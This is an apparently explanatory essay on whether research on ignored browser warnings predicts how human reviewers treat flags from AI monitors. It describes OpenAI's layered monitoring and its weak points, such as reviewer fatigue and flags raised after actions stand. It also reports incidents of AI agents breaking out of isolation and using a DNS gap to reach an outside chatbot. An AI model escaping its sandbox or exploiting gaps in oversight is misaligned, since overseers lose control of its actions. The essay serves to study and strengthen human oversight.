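# Do the findings on ignored security warnings predict how human reviewers treat flags from AI monitors?

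## Security warnings, AI monitors and the people who answer them

A security warning is a message that interrupts computer users when they are about to do something that may be dangerous, such as opening a website that may be an imitation of the real one. Researchers have studied how people respond to these warnings for about two decades and have repeatedly found that people dismiss many of them. An AI monitor, which is a much newer tool, is an automated system, often itself a language model, that examines what another AI system does and flags suspicious cases. Someone then has to decide what to do about each flag.

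Companies use monitors mainly on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and visiting websites. Agents are too fast and too numerous for people to watch, so a monitor checks their actions and people review only the ones it flags. This arrangement depends on reviewers actually examining the flags. Their position is quite different from that of browser users, because a security warning interrupts someone who is trying to reach a page, whereas examining flags is the reviewer's job. Many writers nonetheless expect reviewers to ignore flags as browser users ignore warnings.

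### What a browser user sees

Take the certificate warning. When a browser connects to a site whose address begins with "https", the site's server sends a certificate, a digital document in which an outside organisation vouches that the server belongs to the owner of that address. The browser checks that the certificate covers the right address, that it has not expired and that the organisation behind it is one the browser's makers accept. If a check fails, Google's Chrome covers the page with the heading "Your connection is not private", a sentence about attackers who might be after passwords or card numbers, and an error code. A prominent button leads back to safety. A plainer one, "Advanced", opens a line of explanation and a link for going on to the site anyway, which Chrome labels unsafe. (Some sites offer no such link, because their owners have instructed browsers to refuse faulty connections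 altogether.)

The user can therefore leave, or get past the warning with two clicks. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users override, and adherence is the share they obey, so a click-through rate of 30% means adherence is 70%.

Neither number distinguishes dismissal without reading from dismissal after review. For example, a user might read the warning, recognise the office printer, whose certificate has never been valid, and carry on. That is dismissal after review, and probably correct. But most users have no way of telling a harmless case from a dangerous one, because an honest site with a lapsed certificate produces almost the same page as an attacker on a café's wireless network.

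### How a flag reaches a person at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is one of the few developers to have described publicly what happens between an agent's suspicious act and a human decision. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, with a human response after them. (Misalignment, roughly, is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended.)

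Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of one). A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to score how closely they resemble the pattern associated with some kind of bad behaviour. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, a probe takes little extra computation, so OpenAI can run probes on everything. A probe produces only a score and gives no reasons for it.

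Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did. It uses far more compute per case than a probe, but it can take context into account. For example, a command that deletes a folder looks alarming on its own, but the transcript may show that the user asked for it.

Layer 2 is an investigative agent and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. An agent can take its own steps to follow a lead as well as judge a text. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, from August 2026, reports that OpenAI's automated investigators check a model's reasoning and tool use for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

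In the last step, a high-priority alert pages OpenAI's security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A responder who is still unsure by then, or has not finished investigating, therefore has to stop the agent. OpenAI announced its tighter monitoring that month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, partly in response to an incident in which its models broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

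日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives the times for an example from the following month. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a gap in the training environment's configuration of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes. A person began to check three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then kept the training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and it added two independent layers of blocking.

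Staff responded to this flag within three minutes, so they did not ignore it. Most of the delay came after a person had started to look. If OpenAI had graded the alert as high priority, the responders overran the 30-minute limit by about two hours. Inattention is a poor explanation for that delay. A better one, though it is a guess, is that the responders were unsure what the agent was doing or who could order a halt. Carrying out a halt now adds little to the wait, because OpenAI's Control Room, a central control for its research work, cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

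The best public figures on how many flags people at OpenAI get are from March 2026, when the company had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had by then monitored tens of millions of trajectories, a trajectory being the full run of an agent's steps on a task. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, and many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour on purpose. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI keeps for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model works to a hidden plan of its own. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the alerts.

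A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, shared between two teams. Someone who supervises a coding agent can easily click "approve" that many times in one sitting. If OpenAI's reviewers did turn out to be careless, the number of alerts would be a weak explanation. But the March figures cover only coding agents that staff used inside the company. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all use of its frontier models in research, where it once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The reviewers' workload may have grown a great deal since the spring.

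OpenAI also reported in March that the monitor had caught every interaction that employees had separately complained about, as well as others they had missed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because employees are most likely to notice obvious cases. The October account adds harder tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current internal traffic. A test of the whole process would have to follow a simulated attack past the last automated layer and record what the human reviewer decided.

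### Warnings, prompts and flags

A permission prompt is a request that an AI agent's user approve an action, such as installing a program or deleting a file. It falls between a browser's security warning and an AI monitor's flag, though writers on AI oversight often treat all three as the same thing. The prompt appears because the action is of a certain type, so it would appear even for a harmless deletion. Most of the discussion about people rubber-stamping AI concerns these prompts, and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do approve most of them.

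| | Security warning | Permission prompt | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A failed check, such as an invalid certificate | The type of action the agent wants to take | A monitor's finding that a case is suspicious |
| Who sees it | Whoever is using the computer | The person who gave the agent its task | An assigned reviewer, whose job is to examine flags |
| Does it interrupt other work? | Yes | Yes, often many times in one task | Usually not; handling it is the work |
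| Evidence that comes with it | A general description and an error code | The proposed command, rarely a reason to suspect it | The transcript, often with the monitor's reasons |
| Who is accountable for the answer | In practice nobody, though the user may bear the loss | The user, loosely | The reviewer, whose decision the employer can record and check |
| What happens if nobody answers | The page stays blocked | The agent waits | The action usually stands |

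The bottom row is important because doing nothing keeps a browser user safe but often doesn't stop an agent. The user has to act to take the risk, whereas many monitors examine actions that the agent has already taken. OpenAI's system worked this way in March, although the company hoped that a faster version could check actions before they happened. If a reviewer ignores a flag raised after the action, the agent carries on. The 30-minute rule is an attempt to reverse that default for the most serious alerts.

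Reviewers are also more accountable than browser users, because a company can recheck a reviewer's decisions, while nobody goes back over a browser user's clicks. OpenAI returns to the alerts from internal use when it prepares its most capable models for release, to see whether the models' behaviour has changed. A reviewer who closes flags unread therefore runs some risk that a colleague will notice.

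Real systems do not always fit the columns. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to work with a feature called Auto-Review, which judges whether an action looks risky and hands the risky ones back to the user. The suspicion behind such a request makes it like a flag, but it lands on someone who was busy with something else, and that person may want the task finished. If findings about browser users carry over anywhere in AI oversight, it ought to be to cases like this and to ordinary permission prompts. Carrying them over to an assigned reviewer takes a further argument. (An engineer whom a high-priority alert wakes at three in the morning is a reviewer too, and certainly interrupted.)

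### Habituation, habit and fatigue

The claim that reviewers will "tune out" can mean several things. One is habituation, in which a person responds less to a stimulus because it has been repeated. The person doesn't decide to ignore it, just as someone who lives by a railway stops hearing the trains without choosing to. A habituated user looks at the fiftieth warning but takes in less of it than of the first.

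A habit is a learned action that a familiar cue triggers automatically. A person acting from habit may see the warning clearly but click "approve" before thinking about it. Habituation instead reduces how much of the warning a person takes in, so a remedy for one may do little for the other. A new colour or layout might draw attention back to a warning that users no longer notice, but it would do less to stop a practised click if the button stayed in the same place.

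Approval fatigue means that people approve requests less carefully when there are many of them, whatever the cause. Saying that users approve carelessly because of approval fatigue therefore restates the pattern without explaining it.

People may also deliberately give alerts less attention. Someone who has checked fifty alerts and found them all false may reasonably spend less time on the next one. From the outside, this looks just like habituation, because the response weakens as alerts accumulate. But if the alerts become more accurate, a person who was reasoning from experience should start to take them seriously again, perhaps after a while, whereas a habituated person has no particular reason to.

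### How many of the flags are true

How reasonable it is to discount a flag depends on arithmetic, and the arithmetic is harsh when bad actions are rare. It needs a few quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad before any monitor looks at them. The catch rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are true. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

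precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are bad and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose that 10,000 agents take a hundred actions each, and that 1 action in 10,000 is bad. Of the million actions, 100 are bad and 999,900 are harmless. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad actions produces 90 true flags. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless actions, so reviewers receive 10,089 flags, of which fewer than one in a hundred is true. The table gives this result and those for lower false-positive rates, with the time reviewers would need at an assumed five minutes per flag.

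| False-positive rate | True flags | All flags | Precision | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,089 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,090 | 8.3% | 91 hours |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 180 | 50% | 15 hours |

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would leave reviewers with 111 false flags for each true one. Catching every bad action at the same false-positive rate would raise the share of flags that are true only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For a flag to be as likely true as false, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

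The base rate affects precision just as much. If 1 action in 1,000 were bad, the monitor with the 1% false-positive rate would reach a precision of 8.3%, the same as the better monitor in the original example. The same monitor can therefore have high precision in a test full of planted attacks and low precision on ordinary work.

A high dismissal rate does not show that reviewers are careless if most flags are false. At a precision of 0.9%, a perfect reviewer dismisses 99.1% of flags, and a reviewer who dismisses everything unread disagrees with the perfect one on only 90 of the 10,089. The same caution applies to a high click-through rate on browser warnings, if most of those warnings are false. To measure whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to know which few flags are true and check how the reviewers handle them.

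The same arithmetic explains why a company would use several layers of monitoring before flags reach its staff. If a second monitor checked the 10,089 flags and passed on 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, people would see 81 true flags and about 100 false ones, a precision of 45%. But the second monitor would also drop nine true flags, so people would never see those nine bad actions or the ten that the first monitor missed. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the same innocent-looking or alarming-looking transcripts mislead both, the gain is smaller.

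OpenAI's figures from March suggest a lower false-positive rate for moderate alerts than any in the table. If "tens of millions" of trajectories means at least 20 million, then 1,000 moderate alerts come to no more than 1 in 20,000. Even if every alert had been false, the rate would have been about 0.005% per trajectory, and lower still per action, since a trajectory contains many actions. Precision is harder to judge, because it depends on how many of the alerts concerned real misbehaviour, and the cases that staff provoked on purpose make the total hard to interpret.

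### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why people ignore alerts, and they lead to different predictions about assigned reviewers. The first is that people stop noticing alerts they see repeatedly, so reviewers who see enough flags will stop taking them in, just as computer users did. Some researchers hold instead that people heed warnings that are credible and well designed, in which case a reviewer who gets good evidence and a workable choice should do well. A third explanation is that people's responses depend mainly on first-impression trust, which they form on first contact from looks, reputation or early performance. A reviewer who already thinks well of an agent would then explain its flags away. The fourth is that responses depend on how often alarms are false and how rare real problems are. On this view, reviewers would be prone to the cry-wolf effect (slower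 or rarer response to alarms after many false ones) and the prevalence effect (the tendency of people searching for a target to miss it more often when it is rare).

A better monitor would not show which of the four views is right. If the false-positive rate in the example fell from 1% to 0.1%, the reviewer would see about a ninth as many flags, have more reason to believe each one, and find a true one in every 12 flags instead of every 112. If the reviewer then did better work, at least three of the four views could explain the improvement.

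## The view that repetition dulls reviewers as it dulls computer users

Habituation does not depend on a person's character, so a conscientious reviewer should habituate just as a careless one does. Biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, from single-celled protozoa to people. It is useful because an animal that stops reacting to harmless stimuli has more energy for the ones that matter. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. They concluded that habituation to warnings is an "obligatory neurobiological response", not wilful carelessness, and that training users to try harder would not be enough on its own.

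If repetition dulls people's response to warnings, it should affect anyone who looks at similar alerts all day, including reviewers whose job is to examine flags. Reviewers might be affected more, since they see far more alerts than browser users do.

### How habituation works

The researchers who apply habituation to security warnings rely on dual-process theory, which Groves and Thompson published in 1970. According to the theory, the brain forms a model of a stimulus when a person first sees it, and unconsciously compares the stimulus with that model when the person sees it again. If the two match, the brain holds back its response, and the person relies on the model instead of inspecting the stimulus afresh. Each repetition makes the model more stable, which weakens the next response further. If the stimulus doesn't match, the response grows stronger again, which is called sensitisation.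 The theory is called "dual-process" because the response at any moment depends on the balance between habituation and sensitisation.

Suppose a reviewer opens a flag that has the same red banner, layout and headline ("possible data theft") as the 39 before it. On this theory, the reviewer perceives the new flag partly from memory of the earlier ones. Four properties follow, and each predicts something about the reviewer's work.

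| Property of habituation | Explanation | Prediction for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decline with repetition | Each exposure strengthens the stored model | Inspection becomes shallower as similar flags accumulate |
| Partial recovery after a rest | The model fades while the stimulus is absent, but not completely | Inspection is better at the start of a shift than at the end of the last one, and the gain shrinks over time |
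| Generalisation, or spread to similar stimuli | A new stimulus can be close enough to the stored model to match it | A rare and serious flag gets little attention if it looks like a routine one |
| Renewed response to a changed stimulus | A mismatch sets off sensitisation | Changing the look of flags restores some attention, even if the flags are no more accurate |

The prediction about changed appearance is the most useful for telling the explanations apart. A reviewer who discounts flags because most have been false has no reason to take a flag more seriously when its banner changes color. Recovery after a rest is a weaker test, because rest would also help a reviewer who was tired.

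### Brain scans and eye tracking

Researchers at first mostly inferred habituation from behaviour. In browser data, for example, the most common certificate error was also the one users were most likely to ignore. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviews this work, including a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that came closer to measuring attention. The experimenters showed online workers the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. This is worrying for reviewers because a true flag may differ from a run of false ones by only a line or two.

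Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for habituation using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates how active each part of the brain is from changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears. People habituated to it less, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked their mouse movements.

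A single session can't show whether a night's rest undoes the loss. To find out, Vance, Kirwan and their co-authors scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements in the scanner. (The 2017 and 2018 papers both report this experiment, so they do not count as separate evidence for it.) Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each:

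- 20 security warnings that always looked the same, four times each
- 20 security warnings in four versions each, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom
- 20 screenshots of ordinary software, four times each
- 20 screenshots of ordinary software that were new that day, once each

The researchers used the new screenshots to distinguish habituation from tiredness. Tired participants should respond less to every image, whereas habituated participants should respond less only to images they had seen before. To keep participants engaged, the researchers asked them to rate each warning's severity on a four-point scale.

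The scans showed brain activity falling with repetition within each day, including in the pathways that process vision. Activity in the insula, a region linked to arousal and the anticipation of bad events, fell over the week. The average number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per image also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Participants regained only about 0.4 of a fixation overnight, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant overnight recovery in brain activity. Fixations fell somewhat more slowly for the changing warnings, by about 0.09 per further viewing in the researchers' model of the whole week, against 0.12 for warnings that always looked the same.

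On the fifth day, though, participants still looked at an image for about 2.1 of the three seconds, compared with 2.3 on the first. They also had less reason to look, because they had already seen each warning up to 16 times, its content never changed, and they could rate a picture they recognised without studying it again. A flag about a new action by a different agent contains information the reviewer has not seen, so a reviewer who looked at it less would miss more.

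In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues tested whether people habituate to warnings differently than to other things on a screen. They scanned the brains of 22 people who saw 20 warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software six times each, along with 20 screenshots that appeared only once. Warnings produced more activity than the screenshots in several regions, including the front of the insula, but activity in those regions declined similarly with repetition for both.

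This result can support either side. If the brain habituates to warnings and to pictures of a spreadsheet program in much the same way, it will presumably habituate to flags too. But people use familiar spreadsheet programs competently all day, so this decline in response must often be harmless. Kirwan and colleagues also found that as images repeated, activity rose in the default mode network, a set of regions associated with mind-wandering. Participants still answered on 96% of trials. They only had to say whether an image was common or uncommon in their experience, which hardly tests careful judgement, but the falling brain response evidently didn't stop them from answering.

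Neuroscientists also disagree about why the response falls. One explanation is that neurons respond less for a while after firing. Another is that the brain predicts what is coming and responds less when the prediction is right. Kirwan and colleagues support the prediction account by citing experiments in which the size of the effect depended on how often people expected a stimulus to repeat. If that account is right, "obligatory" is too strong. A reviewer who expects each flag to differ from the last might habituate less, and habituation would partly resemble learning from past alarms.

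### Three weeks of app warnings

Vance and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that a user who pays little attention to a warning might still obey it, having recognised it at a glance and decided long ago to do the safe thing. They therefore followed the scans with a field experiment that measured what people did.

The researchers built an app store and had students use it on their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students had to download, install and rank three apps out of ten. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed what the app wanted permission to do. Most of the permissions were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Four were not:

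- charging purchases to the user's credit card
- deleting the user's photos
- recording audio at any time
- selling the user's web-browsing data

The researchers told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of these, and quizzed them to make sure they knew which ones were banned. They also warned the students that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. To make the danger believable, the researchers pretended that the store was unconnected to them.

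The warning always looked the same for 55 students, although the permissions listed on it varied. For the other 47, its appearance changed each time among 16 designs, half of them animated. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the apps with a banned permission. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% in the group whose warnings looked the same and 76% in the group whose warnings changed.

The decline took surprisingly few warnings. An average student saw 4.74 a day, or about 71 over the three weeks. The researchers' statistical model makes it possible to see how a small effect added up. It works with the odds of refusing a risky app, which are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of installing. In the group whose warnings looked the same, the odds started at about 8 to 1, and each warning multiplied them by about 0.973. After 71 warnings,

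8 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1.2

Odds of 1.2 to 1 mean a 54% chance of refusing, close to the 55% that the researchers observed. When the warnings' appearance changed, each warning multiplied the odds by about 0.988, so after 71 warnings the odds kept about 43% of their starting value instead of about 15%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing, but that estimate is uncertain because it is only 1.9 standard errors from zero.

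The students might have become less careful for other reasons. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings, a cry-wolf explanation that Vance and colleagues raise. Refusing an app was also a nuisance, because the student then had to choose another, which might be risky too. But both groups faced these conditions, and only one kept seeing the same design. These explanations therefore cannot easily account for the 21-point gap between the groups, though they could account for some or all of the 11 points that the group with changing warnings lost.

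The changing warnings probably weren't just better warnings, since both groups started at 87%. Habit is harder to rule out. A student who has learned to tap through a familiar screen might stop when the screen flips or moves, even if they had always paid attention to it. The experiment shows that repeating the same warning affects how people respond, but it does not establish that they had stopped seeing it.

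The students had not forgotten which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the banned permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Nor were the dangerous cases rare, as they made up 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings, or 37%. People who knew what to look for, had instructions to look for it and met it often still missed or ignored it more and more. (The figures leave out 32 of the original 134 students, who took part for less than about half of the experiment.)

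This is the best evidence for applying the security findings to reviewers, much better than the brain scans. The students differed slightly from ordinary users because they had a rule to apply to each case. Their work resembled a very simple form of review, in which the layout stayed the same and the important words changed.

### From routine notifications to rare warnings

Generalisation implies that a person can be habituated to a warning before seeing it for the first time. Someone who has tuned out calendar reminders, for example, will often fail to give a security warning their full attention. The effect is well established in neurobiology, and *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, by Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, examines how habituation to frequent software notifications may carry over to infrequent security warnings.

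Some earlier behavioural results fit this idea. Vance and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Krol and colleagues in which 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of those, 56% later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues found that people remembered how they had responded to one browser warning and applied the same response to others, even when the risk was different.

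Neither result shows that habituation was responsible. People can be wrong about why they did something, and habituated people would be unlikely to remember their reasons clearly. Someone who applies a remembered answer to a new warning could be acting out of habit, but could equally be making a reasonable guess because they can't tell the warnings apart.

The concern for AI monitoring is that reviewers will learn from routine flags how much attention to give a flag, and then give no more to a serious one. Most reviewers will see very few serious cases, so they will have little experience to correct this habit. The more alike the alerts are, the more the habit should carry over from routine flags to serious ones. OpenAI pages staff for high-priority alerts, which at least makes those alerts different from entries in a queue. The benefit might fade if the same people were also paged for minor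 faults several times a week.

### What people say about AI oversight

The claim that people will stop paying attention to AI agents is now common, including among companies that sell them. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, said that people who repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions start by doing a good job, then do an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*).

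Brandwine's reasons for this differ from habituation, though they sound similar. One is the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. Brandwine's example is a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day in an emergency room but loses discipline after weeks of false ones. The false alarms teach the nurse, wrongly in the end, that alarms can wait. Habituation would weaken the nurse's response even if the alarms were true.

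Amazon's alternative is to track who is responsible for each agent. Every agent has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and whoever deployed it is accountable for any damage it does, even if they didn't approve each step. That might make people more careful about what they deploy, but it would not stop a reviewer from habituating to flags.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop looking closely at what they approve, and that people who rely on AI for long enough lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

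Most of their case rests on arguments other than habituation. They cite research on automation bias (accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong), the loss of skills and the amount that an overseer has to keep in mind. They also appeal to a "dual-process theory", by which they mean the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, not the theory of Groves and Thompson. Because the two theories share a name, a reader could easily think that the brain scans support the whole argument.

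Mitchell and colleagues identify a way the problem might be worse with agents than with browser warnings. Certificate warnings don't change when people ignore them, but developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful oversight even harder. Mitchell and colleagues infer that this feedback loop is possible from related problems, such as models learning to flatter users, but they haven't measured it in approvals of agents' actions.

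They also reply to the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a fair point about how hard the task is, but it doesn't depend on repetition, since it would apply to the first action a person authorised.

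Other companies have made similar claims about permission prompts. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation on agent security. Microsoft argued in its response that only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome should go to a person. Researchers at Google DeepMind have warned of attacks designed to wear down the people who approve an agent's actions.

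Nearly all of these statements are about users who approve requests while trying to get something done. Mitchell and colleagues say they focus on people who are both user and overseer. The statements show little about someone who has no stake in the agent's task and whose only job is to examine suspicious cases.

### From students with phones to assigned reviewers

Whether a reviewer's inspection of flags would decline as the students' did probably depends on how much of the decision is the same every time. Glancing at a short summary in a standard layout and deciding whether anything in it is forbidden is very like checking the app permissions. When a reviewer has to read a transcript and work out why an agent ran a command, the repeated layout is a small part of what they look at. Habituation should therefore do more damage when reviewers decide whether to open a case than when they investigate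 it. A company that asks its reviewers to skim summaries first may be exposing them to habituation at the point where a mistake is hardest to recover from.

Seeing few flags does not protect reviewers much from habituation either. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and the share of risky apps they rejected still fell by 32 percentage points when the warnings' design stayed the same. OpenAI's reviewers had a similarly light load in March, though an individual reviewer may well have seen only one or two alerts a day.

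A better reason for doubt is that a reviewer's purpose differs from the students'. The students needed three apps and had to get past each warning to finish the day's task. A reviewer's job is to find real problems. This difference shrinks if the employer measures reviewers by how many flags they close, because dismissing a flag then becomes the quick way to finish, as installing the app was for the students. Reviewers may also be held more accountable. The threat to the students' course credit did not prevent the decline, but nobody carried out the threat during the experiment, whereas a reviewer's colleagues may regularly recheck past decisions.

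Repetition can also help. Marketing researchers distinguish a "wear-in" period, when repeating an advertisement makes it more effective, from a later "wear-out" period, when it loses its effect. Kirwan and colleagues note that research on security warnings has found only the decline. That may be because people have so little to learn from a warning. Reviewers who have read 200 transcripts have had a chance to learn what ordinary work looks like, and might need less time to spot something strange. Faster reviews are therefore poor evidence of habituation unless the reviewers also miss more problems.

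An employer could test the idea by varying the appearance of flags at random for half of its reviewers, keeping the evidence and the false-positive rate the same, and including a few cases it already knew to be bad. If the reviewers who saw changing flags caught more of these cases, and their advantage grew over several weeks as it did for the students, the flags' unchanging appearance would be part of the problem. If the two groups missed equally many of these cases, the employer would have good reason to look at how often its flags are false before redesigning them.

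## The view that people heed warnings that are credible and well designed

Another explanation for ignored warnings is that many are either usually wrong or so badly worded and laid out that people can't tell what to do. Most of the evidence for this comes from browser makers, who can change a warning for millions of people and count how many obey it.

### Early laboratory studies

The belief that users ignore nearly every warning comes in large part from small laboratory studies. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information on websites and showed them certificate warnings as they did so. On their banks' sites, 90% of participants using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through. On a university library's site, everyone using Internet Explorer did. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews this study and similar ones. In one from 2006, 15 of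 22 participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it, and only one participant could later describe its content.

Even in the laboratory, though, people responded differently to different warnings. Only 55% of Sunshine's participants clicked through the newer Firefox 3 warning on their banks' sites. The differences were larger in a 2008 experiment by Egelman and colleagues, who told 60 people they were in a study about shopping and then sent them phishing emails, which imitate messages from a real company to steal passwords. Anyone who followed a link saw a warning. Of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which informed people without stopping them, 90% fell for the attack. Internet Explorer's active warning interrupted people, and 45% of those who saw it fell for the attack. Nobody who saw Firefox's active warning did. Interrupting people evidently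 helped, but it doesn't explain why Firefox's active warning worked better than Internet Explorer's, since both interrupted people.

A flag that appears on a dashboard while the agent carries on is like the passive warning. If the flag pauses the agent until somebody decides, it is more like the active ones.

People also look more careless in laboratory studies than they are. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated Sunshine's study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study of a banking site, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those who logged in with their own passwords did. Experiments on AI oversight could have the same problem if volunteers review the actions of a pretend agent and have nothing to lose.

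### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt measured behavior outside the laboratory using telemetry, the usage statistics that browsers send to their makers when users agree. They recorded how people responded to 25,405,944 real warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users overrode.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome | How often the warning was false |
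|---|---|---|---|
| Malware (a site that may install harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% | Almost never |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | Almost never |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% | Probably most of the time |

The lowest rate is about a tenth of the highest, which is hard to square with the idea that people ignore warnings whatever they are like. (Felt worked at Google, whose certificate warning came out worst.)

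The pattern also fits the idea that people are more likely to heed credible warnings. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from Safe Browsing, a Google list of dangerous sites that was so rarely wrong that Akhawe and Felt treated its errors as negligible. Certificate warnings are much less reliable. Weinberger and Felt (2016) say in *A Week to Remember* that the rate of real attacks is unknown, but they believe false alarms are much more common. Within each browser, users overrode certificate warnings roughly three to five times as often as malware and phishing warnings.

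Akhawe and Felt point out that a majority of users heeded five of the six warnings, but the sixth, Chrome's certificate warning, made up about two-thirds of all the warnings they counted. Applying the rates in the table to the whole data set suggests that users overrode about half of the warnings they saw. The Firefox certificate figure is also less reliable than the rest, since it comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing pre-release versions of the browser.

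Chrome's malware warning is another reason to doubt that repetition explains everything. Its click-through rate varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week while its design stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the rate depended on which sites were affected. Chrome blocked a whole page if any part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a listed site, and people may not have believed a warning about a site they trusted. Firefox blocked only the content from the listed site and showed no warning. Its click-through rate stayed within a percentage point of its monthly average.

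### Evidence for and against fatigue

Some of the telemetry does suggest that people were tired of warnings. The most common certificate warning in Chrome was for an untrusted issuer, meaning that the browser did not recognise whoever had vouched for the site. These warnings made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. Warnings for expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4% of them. Users also dealt with untrusted-issuer warnings faster, taking no more than 1.7 seconds over about half of them, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

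Akhawe and Felt attribute this speed to fatigue, but users may have recognised the site. Chrome did not remember a user's decision for long, so someone who relied on an office website with a home-made certificate would have seen the same warning repeatedly. They could click through in a second because they had decided to trust the site months before. An expired certificate is more surprising because it often appears on a site that used to work.

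Of the people who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left the page did so within 3.5 seconds. Since 1.5 seconds is enough time to recognise a warning page but hardly enough to read it, many of those who clicked through must have dismissed the warning without reading it, at least on that occasion.

Other users were clearly thinking. To get past Firefox's certificate warning, they had to open a second box, where an option to remember their decision permanently was already ticked. Users cancelled 14.6% of the times this box opened, and 21.3% of the time they unticked the option, which someone clicking without thinking would have left alone.

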